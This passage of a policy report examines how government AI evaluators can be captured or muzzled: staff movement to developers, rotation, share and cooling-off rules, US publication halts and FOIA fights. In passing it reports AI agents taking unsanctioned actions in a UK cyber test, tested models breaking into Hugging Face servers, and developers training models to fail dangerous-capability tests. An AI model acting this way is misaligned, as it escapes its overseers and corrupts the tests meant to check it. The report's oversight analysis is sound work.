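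Weak capture could also do more harm than its name suggests if people rely too heavily on the fact that a government tested a model. An evaluator might persuade a company to fix nine flaws but understate the seriousness of a tenth. The model would be safer than before, but a hospital or power company might trust it too much.

The events of summer 2026 show how hard it is to prove that a developer has retaliated against an evaluator. The UK institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was behind most of the unsanctioned actions in its failed cyber test, and in September Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1. That sequence would fit a company punishing an embarrassing report, but it would also fit if Anthropic doubted the security of a body that had just lost control of its agents, or if American officials had discouraged it from sharing the model abroad. The institute later published a further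 analysis of Mythos 5's behaviour, but it had less to fear by then because it had already lost early access to the successor. Only the correspondence between the company and the two governments could show which explanation is right.

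## Staff movement, conflicts of interest and rotation

A tester can have personal reasons to go easy on a developer, such as having worked there for years, owning its shares or hoping to get a job there. Critics call the movement of staff between government and industry the revolving door. State evaluators can't simply stop it, because most people who know how to test frontier models learned to do it at a company that builds them.

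### Why testers come from developers and go back

Few people outside the developers have trained a frontier model or spent months attacking one. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, a notice for jobs attacking models' safeguards (closed September 2026), lists former Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind staff among the people a recruit would work with. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became the institute's chief scientist. Paul Christiano led a research team at OpenAI before he became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024.

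In 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct its testing centre, but picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still joining (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal*). Burns's time at Anthropic was reportedly the reason for the change (MeriTalk, *CAISI director Chris Fall stepping down*).

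Elizabeth Kelly moved the other way, from government to industry. As the American institute's first director, she oversaw the agreements that let it test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, and she left in February 2025, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly* lists her current job as Head of Beneficial Deployments at Anthropic. There is no public evidence that she favoured the company while in office, but her move shows that an official can oversee a testing agreement with a company and later work for it.

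Pay is one reason people leave. The British notice sets out five levels:

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The institute can offer these totals only by paying outside the usual government scale for digital staff. At level 7 the allowance makes up almost half the salary. The employer's pension contribution is 28.97% of base pay, excluding the allowance, or about £21,600 a year at the top. These are good salaries for the British civil service, but leading developers pay experienced researchers much more, often partly in shares.

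Short appointments add to the turnover. Some of the institute's staff are on secondment from other organisations, which expect them back. People on fixed-term contracts have to look for their next job while still testing models, and developers are among the few employers who want exactly their skills.

The American centre's leadership has changed even faster. Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months, as Axios reported, and NIST's director took over as acting head. When leaders change that quickly, a developer's staff may know more about its past dealings with the centre than the centre's own staff do.

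### How a move can affect the tests

A tester who hopes for a job at a developer may choose an easier line of attack or leave a harsh sentence out of a report, even if the developer has offered nothing. Since the tester can't know who will be hiring next year, the temptation applies to every company that might make an offer.

Testers who used to work at a developer may be biased for or against their former colleagues. A tester might accept an old friend's explanation of a strange result but check the same explanation from a stranger. Someone who left on bad terms might doubt an explanation they would otherwise accept. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inspects American nuclear plants, defines objectivity in *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* as freedom from both partiality and antagonism.

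People can also absorb an industry's assumptions through contact alone. According to ProMarket, lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, constantly meet lawyers who defend companies but rarely meet those who sue on behalf of investors, so they may pick up the defence lawyers' hostility to private lawsuits. AI testers likewise seldom talk to anyone a model has harmed.

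Owning shares in a developer creates a more direct conflict of interest. Suppose a researcher leaves a developer for a government job paying £110,000 and keeps £1 million of the company's shares. A report that lowered the share price by 5% would cost the researcher £50,000, nearly half their annual salary. Selling the shares removes that financial interest, but the researcher still has friends at the company and assumptions formed there.

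The last danger is that a tester takes knowledge to a competitor, which is a leak as well as a conflict of interest. A tester who has examined models from three developers and then joins one of those developers knows something about how the other two build and protect theirs. The tester may also know which questions the evaluator asks and what score would cause alarm, so the new employer could prepare its next model for the test. Secrecy duties continue after the job ends, but a former tester may still use a rival's idea without remembering where it came from. These risks exist even if the tester was fair throughout the job.

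### Evidence from patents, securities and banks

No one appears to have measured whether AI testers are lenient toward future employers. Studies of this question in other fields have had mixed results. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) provides the best evidence of leniency. It studies examiners at the US patent office, who decide whether inventors get patents. Many of them later join the law firms that file the applications. An examiner with two years' experience earned about $75,000 to $104,000 in 2024, while a new patent attorney could earn as much as $160,000.

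Tabakovic and Wollmann linked more than a million patent applications to the examiner who decided each one and to the firms that later hired examiners. The patent office assigns applications roughly at random within each technical specialism, so examiners couldn't simply pick the strong ones from firms they liked. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. At that rate, an examiner who normally approved 60 applications in 100 would approve about 68 to 71 in 100 from a future employer.

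A sceptic could answer that examiners simply liked those firms' work and therefore went to work for them. Several further results count against this:

- Examiners also granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to other firms in the same postal area as the one that eventually hired them, which suggests they were trying to please several possible employers.
- The effect was stronger in years when firms were hiring.
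- Examiners who later left favoured firms near their old university, where they were likely to look for work, but those who stayed at the patent office didn't.
- Patents granted to a future employer received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a sign of lower quality.

Career hopes seem to have had a different effect on SEC lawyers. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 of them through 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% left for private law firms. Those who joined firms specialising in SEC defence had got tougher results, not the milder penalties that would be expected if they had been currying favour. An increase in a firm's specialisation from the median to the 75th percentile was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings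 and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

Their explanation is that these firms want people who understand enforcement, so lawyers have a reason to show how good they are at it. But there were also signs of leniency, with some outcomes weaker when lawyers who later joined specialist firms had worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or when they joined firms with many former SEC staff. Lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms were no softer or tougher than their colleagues, though that comparison used a smaller sample. The study also couldn't cover cases the SEC chose not to bring, and quietly dropping a case may be the easiest way for a lawyer to do a favour.

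*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares how state and federal examiners rated the same US banks. By law, the two groups take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed cycle of 12 or 18 months. Because the schedule determines who examines a bank, neither group should systematically see banks in worse condition. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. The gap was widest in the score for a bank's management, which leaves the most room for judgement. States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures.

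Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners were more lenient mainly because they worried about the local economy and had less money and expertise, and found no support for the revolving door as an explanation. For the same reasons, a thinly staffed AI evaluation office in a ministry that wants AI investment might be lenient even if none of its staff ever planned to join a developer.

The effects therefore depend on the agency, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The good and bad of the revolving door depend on context* (2025) also concludes from the wider literature. They probably also depend on why the new employer is hiring. A developer that hires someone to attack its models wants skill at finding flaws, which gives an ambitious tester good reason to find them while still in government. A developer that hires a director or policy official may want their contacts and good reputation with ministers,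 which gives those officials more reason to avoid conflict. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, found the research on SEC enforcement staff inconclusive, while the blog cites work on the heads of SEC divisions as a reason to worry about cultural bias at the top. Among AI evaluators too, the people who approve a report's wording may need closer oversight than those who run the tests.

The patent results are also hard to apply to AI testing because a patent examiner decides largely alone, while AI testers work in teams. Automated scores leave testers less room to favour a developer than a patent decision leaves an examiner. Testers have the most discretion in choosing follow-up tests, deciding how much effort to put into elicitation and wording their conclusions.

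### How rotation works

Rotation limits how long one official can oversee the same company. The NRC has stationed inspectors at nuclear plants since 1978, and its system combines a time limit with smaller checks along the way:

1. The NRC assigns an inspector to a plant, and the inspector lives in the surrounding community.
2. Each year the inspector spends at least a week inspecting another site. A manager watches the inspector at work, if practicable, and records a judgement of their objectivity in the annual appraisal.
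3. When the assignment ends, the inspector passes on duties and knowledge of the site to a successor, following the NRC's *Senior Resident and Resident Inspector Site Turnover* (2019).
4. The inspector moves to a different plant or another job. The limit applies to one site, and inspectors can spend as many years in the role as they like.

The time limit has been hard to enforce. According to *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation*, an early report from GAO, Congress's audit office, the NRC planned to move inspectors at least every five years but held back because it feared many would resign. Each move cost an inspector an average of $7,700 beyond what the government paid. The limit was later seven years, and in September 2025 the commission approved an increase to ten (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*) because it was still struggling to fill the posts. Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner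 Hanson’s Comments on SECY-25-0042*, attributed part of the difficulty to the forced moves. The NRC reported that seven of its plant offices fell below 90% of their planned staffing that year.

The NRC raised the limit from seven years to ten so that it would have enough inspectors, not because it had found that ten years was as safe for objectivity. It accepted that this would allow more familiarity between inspectors and the people they inspect.

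Bank supervisors use shorter limits. According to GAO's *Big bank regulators at risk of influence* (2019), lead examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises the largest American banks, move to a different large bank every five years. Other staff review their findings before the bank receives the final conclusions. The Federal Reserve also uses a five-year limit for comparable staff.

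The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a third bank supervisor, rotates its lead examiners but not the case managers who handle large banks. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) recommended rotating case managers too, because they make important decisions and can grow close to a bank's management. The FDIC disagreed. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* reported that GAO has since repeated the advice in a letter. Case managers aren't always on site, which may be why the FDIC's rotation rules didn't cover them. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake by rotating its testers but leaving one official in charge of relations with a developer for years.

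### Would rotation work for AI testers?

A five-year rotation limit, copied from banking, would have had no effect so far. The British and American institutes date from November 2023, so no tester at either has reached five years, and many will leave before they do. An AI evaluator would need a limit of perhaps two years to rotate anyone. But two years covers several generations of models, and a tester who has worked with one company's systems for that long knows its tools, its working habits and which of its engineers answer questions frankly. A newcomer given ten working days to test a model has little time to learn this.

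Evaluators also have few companies to rotate between. Only a handful build leading closed models, whereas the OCC's large-bank programme covered 28 institutions in March 2024. Even in banking, keeping examiners at a distance has drawbacks. A review recommended moving the OCC's resident examiners out of the largest banks, but its leader admitted that they would have to fly in regularly to areas with one national bank and few others nearby, according to American Banker's *Examiners in residence should be pulled out of megabanks*.

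Rotating testers between developers gives them less time to form a loyalty to any one company, but it conflicts with need-to-know rules because each tester learns more companies' secrets. Suppose an evaluator has four lead testers, each assigned to a different developer, and they swap every two years. After eight years, every lead will have worked closely with all four developers. A leak would then do more damage, and each lead would be more valuable to hire.

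Rotation also does little to stop testers from favouring companies they hope to work for. In a field this small, a rotated tester moves from one possible employer to another, and the patent examiners favoured possible employers as well as actual ones. Rotation mainly reduces personal loyalty and the influence of assumptions specific to one company, but it can't remove assumptions that the whole industry shares.

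Evaluators can get much of the benefit of rotation without moving specialists. The British institute's misuse team already shares its findings with Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, so its members compare companies as part of their work. The institute could leave them in place and rotate the official who manages the relationship with each developer and the person who approves the report. It could also adapt the NRC's practice of sending inspectors elsewhere for a week each year by having someone from another team repeat part of a test. The agreement in the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* allows for transfers of experts between the two countries, which would widen the choice of reviewers if developers and security officials accept them.

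Rotation may matter more as evaluators start working inside the companies. Kalkar and colleagues report that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work on their premises with "employee-like" privileges. Embedded evaluators would share a canteen and a schedule with the people they examine, much as nuclear inspectors do. A time limit on these placements would be sensible from the start.

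### Shares, former employers and later jobs

The UK AISI, the American centre and the EU AI Office are all part of larger administrations, so general rules for public servants apply to their staff.

| | UK AISI | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Staff declare holdings they could affect, and the department can order a sale | Criminal law bars work on matters that affect their own finances, with exceptions for small holdings | Staff can't keep holdings that could impair their independence in companies the institution oversees |
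| Former employer | Staff declare a conflict and managers decide | Staff normally avoid specific matters involving the employer for a year | Staff declare a conflict and managers decide |
| Next job | Some moves need approval for up to two years | Leavers can never represent others to the government on specific matters they handled, and senior officials can't lobby their old agency for a year | Staff report new jobs for two years, and the Commission can forbid a conflicting one |

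Some of these rules fit AI testing well, though none was written for it. British officials may need approval to take a new job if they have seen commercially sensitive information about the new employer's competitors, as most people who test several developers' models have. The department can then impose a waiting period or other conditions. The institute's job notice refers applicants to the Civil Service Code but doesn't mention a waiting period or a limit on owning shares, so a recruit from a developer would have to ask whether either applies.

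The cleanest remedy for a financial conflict is to sell the shares that create it, but this can be expensive for recruits whose shares are hard to sell or who would forfeit part of a share grant. An evaluator can make a divestment rule easier to follow by naming the companies it covers. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's supplement to the federal ethics rules bars many of its staff from owning shares in nuclear companies on a published list.

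Recusal means keeping a person off any test in which they have an interest. It is less burdensome than divestment when it applies to one person, but a heavy burden when it applies to a whole team. If a third of a small team came from the same developer, recusing them all from testing its models for a year would remove the people who understand those models best. Managers also need to know who has a conflict. American Banker's *OCC needs better processes for avoiding regulatory capture* reports that GAO found poor data collection kept the OCC from applying its conflict policy when it chose examination teams.

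Friendships are harder to write rules for. The NRC's *Conduct of Employees* (2025) tells inspectors to seek guidance about friendships with a plant's employees, including former NRC colleagues who now work there. It says attending parties and picnics for plant staff is inappropriate except in an official capacity, but it lets inspectors eat in the cafeteria if they pay the normal price. AI researchers socialize at conferences, in shared houses and in online groups, so a similar rule would cover a large part of some testers' social lives.

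A cooling-off period makes a departing official wait before taking a job or before contacting former colleagues. American rules mostly restrict contact. POGO's *Former SEC enforcer joins major law firm* describes how Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former head of enforcement, couldn't appear before the agency for his new firm's clients for a year but could still advise behind the scenes. This gap is serious for AI testing, because a former tester can help a developer prepare for the next evaluation without contacting the government. A one-year ban on taking the job would work better, because AI changes so quickly that much of what the tester knew would be out of date by the end.

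Such a ban would also discourage people from joining. Tabakovic and Wollmann explicitly decline to recommend cooling-off periods based on their results, because good candidates may refuse a job that rules out their best next one, and the prospect of that next job may make people work harder. A narrower rule would reduce these problems. An evaluator could pay departing testers to stay away for a few months from work that uses competitors' secrets, or bar them from preparing models for its tests while letting them do other research.

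If a bank hires a lead examiner who examined it in the previous 18 months, the FDIC reviews that examiner's working papers for signs of bias, without delaying the move. GAO found that the FDIC had no process for asking departing staff where they were going, so the FDIC could easily miss a case. An AI evaluator that writes down its test plans in advance could do such a review with little effort, by comparing the plan with what the tester ran and reported.

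Secondees need a separate rule because they usually go straight back to the employer who lent them. The simplest rule would bar them from access to their employer's models and its competitors' secrets, although that might leave a developer's secondee with only general research to do. The British institute's notice mentions secondments but does not specify which models a secondee may test.

If two people must sign off on a finding, one official's friendship or job search can't decide it. Reviewers already check the UK institute's test plans, and a second reader of the final wording would extend that protection to the conclusions. But the second person needs time to review the finding and an incentive to challenge it. Patent supervisors have to review every decision, yet Tabakovic and Wollmann say the supervisors' approval is mostly a "rubber stamp", because supervisors are busy and their bosses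 reward them for output. The second person can also soften the finding. Examiners of two banks told GAO they were concerned about FDIC managers who changed conclusions without consulting them or resisted differing views. The OCC's procedures require a record of disagreements between examiners and supervisors, so a later reviewer can see who changed what.

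## Government secrecy and political control of the evaluator

A government can suppress a finding even if no developer objects to it, because it controls its evaluator's budget, leadership and publications. It has good reason to keep some results secret, since they would help attackers, but an official can also cite security to hide an embarrassing result. This makes political interference hard to recognise. Outsiders can better judge a security claim by asking, for each product of an evaluation, what harm publishing it would do.

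### What needs to stay secret

| Product of an evaluation | Main harm from publishing it | What officials could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Developers could train on them, and some contain state secrets | Subjects covered and a few retired examples |
| Attack methods | Other people could repeat the attack | The type of attack and how much effort it took |
| Vulnerabilities | Attackers could exploit them before anyone fixes them | Severity at once, details after a fix |
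| Thresholds | A developer could aim just below the line | A rough guide to which models qualify |
| General methods | Little, if the items stay secret | Scoring rules, token limits and depth of access |
| Access terms | Some commercial details could help competitors | The text of the agreement, with those details removed |
| Overall results | Criminals could learn which model is most useful to them | A verdict on a named model, with its margin of error |
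| Decisions based on the results | Usually none | Who decided, with what authority and why |

A developer that has the test items can train its model on them. This would raise the score on most tests, but on a test for dangerous abilities the developer would want to lower it. Suppose a model solves 80 of an evaluator's 200 hacking tasks, or 40%. Half the tasks then leak, and the developer trains the model to fail them. If the model still solves 40 of the other 100, its score falls to 20%, although it would solve 40% of new tasks. Scores can also rise by accident if the questions reach the web and end up in a later model's training data.

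This justifies keeping the questions secret, along with anything that would let someone reconstruct them, but not the whole standard. A driving examiner can publish the required skills and the marking scheme without revealing the route. Similarly, evaluators can tell a developer that they will test for network attacks, with safeguards off and a limit of 50 million tokens, without revealing the tasks.

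It is harder to decide whether to publish thresholds, because a developer who knows that 30 solved tasks make a model "covered" might adjust a model until it solves 29. The simple public screen that Tech Policy Press suggested would tell companies whether to expect a review without revealing the exact threshold. Publishing methods also requires some care, because a detailed account of how testers got the most out of a model could also serve as instructions for an attacker.

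Developers publish overall results themselves, which weakens the case for the government hiding similar ones. Anthropic, for example, has reported how far Mythos 5 got in attacking the Chrome browser's code. There is even less reason to hide the legal authority for a decision, because it is of no use to a hacker.

### How the American reports stopped

Until June 2026, the American centre published evaluations of named models, including two reports on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On 9 June, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause these reports while they implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account, which relied on unnamed sources. One of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the White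 House's national cyber director. The centre was to continue testing models and working with other agencies.

According to the Journal, the instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A short pause to decide what to classify would be reasonable given that concern. But officials finished the order's voluntary framework by the start of August, and the centre's reports were still missing in November.

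The centre has still published some of its work. It released draft guidance on uplift studies in November, and the joint British and American findings on Kimi K3, a Chinese model that did worse than its American rivals, came out that summer. If officials mainly release findings like those on Kimi K3, the public will learn more about the weaknesses of foreign models than of American ones, even if every published finding is accurate. There is no evidence that officials intend this.

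Congressional objections had begun by 26 June, when Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser in a U.S. Senate (2026) letter to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". The Associated Press dates Congress's questions later, to August. Budd supported the National Security Agency's role in testing. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the DeepSeek reports had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. In an August letter, also on a U.S. Senate (2026) website, senators called for a statutory framework and asked the administration to explain its policy within 30 days in an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary.

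By then officials had met their deadline for finishing the voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 4 August in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The White House went over the framework with leading AI companies that day. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to it, but that the public and much of the industry still don't know which models it covers, what the thresholds are or who the "trusted partners" with early access will be.

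In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter asking the president to publish the framework. Semafor counted more than two dozen signatories from the left and the right. According to The Next Web, officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of previews of the framework, and the signatories argued that secrecy strengthens the biggest companies. Selective previews matter for capture as well as fairness, because a company that has seen the rules can prepare for a review its competitors know nothing about.

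### The freedom-of-information suit

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies, and if an exemption covers only part of a record, the agency must release the rest. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent requests to four agencies on 7 August. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that limited resources would delay its answer beyond 20 days. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September.

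Protect Democracy did not ask for test questions or thresholds. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that the executive order classifies only the benchmarking process, and that the framework's text, the terms of participation and the rules for choosing partners are separate. Its *Complaint* (2026) also quotes a White House official who was asked about the framework in August and said that officials wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" things just because they were unclassified.

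The complaint also makes a practical argument for disclosure. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and METR and another research group had published their own analysis. Protect Democracy argues that companies and researchers now trying to prevent a repeat can't tell whether the government's review checks for this kind of failure. Officials could tell them without releasing any test items.

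The two sides reached an agreement in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce the key documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the official index of what it withheld on 30 October:

| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
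|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

**Exemption 1** protects properly classified information. Officials said disclosure could cause grave damage to national security. That claim is hard to reconcile with the August remark, which implied the framework was unclassified. The official may have spoken imprecisely, or the document may contain a few classified passages. Officials can also classify a record after someone requests it, under stricter rules. If only some passages are classified, this exemption alone wouldn't justify withholding all seven pages.

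**Exemption 3** protects information that another statute requires or allows an agency to withhold. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields information companies share with officials about cyber threats and defences. Rules written by the government itself do not obviously qualify.

**Exemption 4**, which protects trade secrets and confidential business information, gives the government a better case. It says the trusted partners come from confidential customer lists that AI companies submitted, and businesses normally keep such lists private. But it could publish the criteria for choosing partners without naming them.

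**Exemption 5** covers material that an agency could keep out of a lawsuit, such as legal advice. The government claimed the deliberative process privilege, which protects advice given before a decision but not usually the final policy. It also claimed the much broader presidential communications privilege. The D.C. Circuit (2025) has restated that this privilege covers whole documents, including final ones. If a judge accepted it for the framework, officials could withhold even the harmless paragraphs. Protect Democracy could answer that a document shared with AI companies is no longer a confidential communication with the president.

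The first messages clearing trusted partners date from more than a month before officials finished the framework, so officials were approving early access before they had settled the rules for it. The only record the government listed as covering the programme's legal authority is a draft order dated three days after Trump abandoned the planned signing of an earlier version. The programme may still be lawful, because companies can share their models voluntarily. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by early November.

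### What the British institute publishes and withholds

The UK AI Security Institute also keeps secrets, but it publishes far more. In February 2024 the British government said the institute would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, and would publish only some of its results. The institute has since become more open in some ways. In May 2024 it identified the models it had tested only by colours, but its report on the July 2026 incident named both models responsible and counted each one's actions.

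| | American centre since June 2026 | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test items | Withheld | Withheld |
| General methods | Draft guidance published in November | Published, with some details withheld |
| Results for closed models | Reports halted | Some published, often by developers |
| Failures in its own tests | No comparable public report | Detailed account of the July incident |
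| Access terms | Withheld | Broad memoranda published, detailed agreements withheld |
| Which unreleased models it is testing | Usually known only from developers | Government declines to comment |

The institute's publications on methods show that an evaluator can explain its work without revealing its test questions. Its study of token limits, for instance, gave outsiders a reason to distrust scores from short runs. Publishing a method also lets others criticise it, which is useful because the institute's errors could mislead ministers.

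The institute has been much less open about access. The public learned from a newspaper that it hadn't tested Mythos 5.1, and no minister has published the full terms on which Anthropic stopped providing access or other companies continue to provide it. The institute publishes its findings by choice, as no AI statute requires it to. Because it sits inside a ministry, a future minister could stop its reports, much as American officials did.

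### Who runs the American centre

Secrecy matters more when the people who run an evaluator can lose their jobs at any time. In April 2026 the Commerce Department replaced Collin Burns, the former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher it had chosen to direct the centre, within days. Accounts of what happened differ:

- The department itself said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Burns was still going through the hiring process at the time.
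- The Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, as MeriTalk relates.
- The Hill reported that the White House pushed him out four days after he started because of his ties to Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*.

The Anthropic explanation is probably right. It fits the timing, since the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk weeks earlier, and no published account gives a specific alternative. But it comes from news reports, which may share the same sources, and the department has not confirmed it on the record.

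Even if it is right, the motive remains unclear. Someone who had just left Anthropic would have had a real conflict of interest in testing its models. But the same concern applied to OpenAI, and the government usually handles such conflicts by barring the person from matters involving their former employer for a year. Officials could also have checked his employment history before choosing him. Hostility to Anthropic seems a better explanation than ethics rules, though both may have played a part. Either way, the centre's staff could reasonably conclude that ties to the wrong company were dangerous, and a tester who believes that may hesitate to report that the company's safeguards work well.

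Chris Fall, who took over, resigned in July. NDTV's *US AI Safety Agency Head Chris Fall Resigns After Three Months* notes that the administration gave no reason. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. But in April the department had announced Fall as the "next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, and the passages Mitchell quotes from the announcement don't mention a short term. In July the department expected to name a successor within weeks, and it still had not done so when the Associated Press checked in November.

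During the same months, the centre lost influence to the national cyber director's office. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the June order assigned work the centre already did to a new group. In July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for fixing software flaws that AI finds, without naming the centre among the agencies involved. Meanwhile, AI companies were sending their customer lists to the cyber director's office. By the autumn, the centre still had the technical staff and the testing agreements, but other offices controlled publication and early access.

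The cyber office was also unstable. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that Cairncross had clashed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also had a large role in AI policy. Cairncross lost his post on 19 November. *Sean Cairncross out as national cyber director* (Otto, 2026) quotes no official reason, but a source close to the White House said Trump supported the firing because Cairncross lacked cyber credentials. His policy chief had joined OpenAI in October, and other senior staff had left after the June order. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, was to take over temporarily. Four days later, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Clayton would fill in instead while Davies sought Senate confirmation. At that point, neither the testing centre nor the cyber office,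 which had halted the centre's reports, had a permanent head.

### Reporting to the White House

In November the Associated Press (AP) reported that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP cited two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and did not name the office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

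Critics worry that officials could alter or mute findings to help the technology industry, and that politics could affect decisions on risks as serious as bioweapons. So far the evidence of muting is much stronger than the evidence of altering. Officials stopped the reports, but nobody has shown that they rewrote a finding. Rewriting would be hard to detect, because without a published report outsiders have nothing to compare with an earlier draft.

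Political pressure could also work against the companies, since an administration in a dispute with a developer might want the developer's models to look more dangerous. In June the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models over a weakness in their safeguards, although Anthropic says the department's own testers considered those safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the centre had been publishing its findings, the department would have had to explain the difference.

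Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. This is plausible for a body with $10 million a year and no permanent director. A president who hears about a serious finding directly can act on it within hours, whereas a report from within the Commerce Department might go unread. No public budget increase has followed yet. The centre could also lose the freedom to publish even as it gains money and attention, so these possible benefits don't really resolve the critics' concerns.

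The informality is itself a problem because, unlike a written order transferring the centre, it may leave almost no record of who could give the centre instructions and who was responsible for the result. The choice of office also affects public access. The cyber director's office and the science office are subject to FOIA, but courts have held that White House staff who only advise the president are not. If testers sent their results to such advisers instead of writing them up at the centre, the public could lose its right to request them.

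### Protecting the people in charge

Giving the director a fixed term would make an early removal more noticeable, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent it. The head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces America's job figures, serves a four-year term, but President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer from that post in August 2025, hours after a weak jobs report.

To restrain a president, Congress would also have to forbid removal without good cause, and the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to do so. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Court held that Congress could not give this protection to the sole head of an agency with significant executive power. It recognised two exceptions. The first covers certain expert commissions and comes from *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). The Trump administration asked the Court to overrule that precedent in *Trump v. Slaughter*, so Congress would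 be unwise to rely on it for a new testing body. The second covers lower-ranking officers with limited duties and no policymaking role.

A director who only measures models and reports the results has a fair claim to that second exception, but one who could block a model's release would not. Congress can therefore probably give the head of an evaluator job security or strong powers, but not both. It would also have to state the job protection explicitly in the law. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood* (2025), the Court held that the health secretary could remove members of a panel of health experts at will, even though the law requires them to be independent and as free as practicable from political pressure.

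Most career staff have firmer protection, because the government normally needs a reason to dismiss them once their probation ends. A rule completed in February 2026 lets the president remove that protection from jobs that influence policy. The rule would be hard to apply to someone who runs automated tests, but easier to apply to the manager who approves the conclusions.

### A duty to publish, and people to check it

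A duty to publish avoids most of these constitutional problems because it controls what the evaluator does instead of who runs it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics went on issuing jobs reports after McEntarfer's removal. For AI, a statute could require a short public summary within, say, 30 days of a model's release. The summary would name the model and give the depth of access, the length of the test, the main results and the types of information withheld. Details of a vulnerability could wait longer, just as security researchers often give software companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it.

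The exception for classified material is the obvious weakness, because officials who want to hide a result may also have the power to classify it. Congress could reduce the problem by specifying the minimum that every summary must contain and requiring officials to give notice when they withhold the rest. If officials disclosed only that the centre had tested a model but couldn't publish its verdict, the public would learn very little, but legislators would know which test to ask about.

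Legislators can receive the secret part in a classified annex, as the senators proposed in August. This lets them compare the full finding with the public summary. But they usually can't disclose what they learn, few of their staff can judge a technical result, and the president's party may control the committee. Sending reports to senior members of both parties would help with the last problem.

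An inspector general is an internal watchdog who can demand an agency's records and report problems to Congress. The Commerce Department's inspector general could investigate whether a manager had changed a finding. But inspectors general have no more job security than the officials they examine. In January 2025 President Trump removed about 17 of them without the notice and reasons the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the removals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. The White House has no inspector general of its own, so an investigation could stall if the instructions to change a finding came from there. GAO, Congress's audit office, may be better placed to follow a finding from one agency to another, and the president can't dismiss its head.

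Both kinds of watchdog depend on someone reporting a problem. Since 2012, American law has protected federal employees who disclose the censorship of research or technical information if they reasonably believe the censorship would create a substantial danger to public safety or break the law. The protection doesn't cover giving classified information to the press, but an employee can take it to an inspector general. A tester would probably find it easier to report censorship with a written plan and draft to show what had changed.

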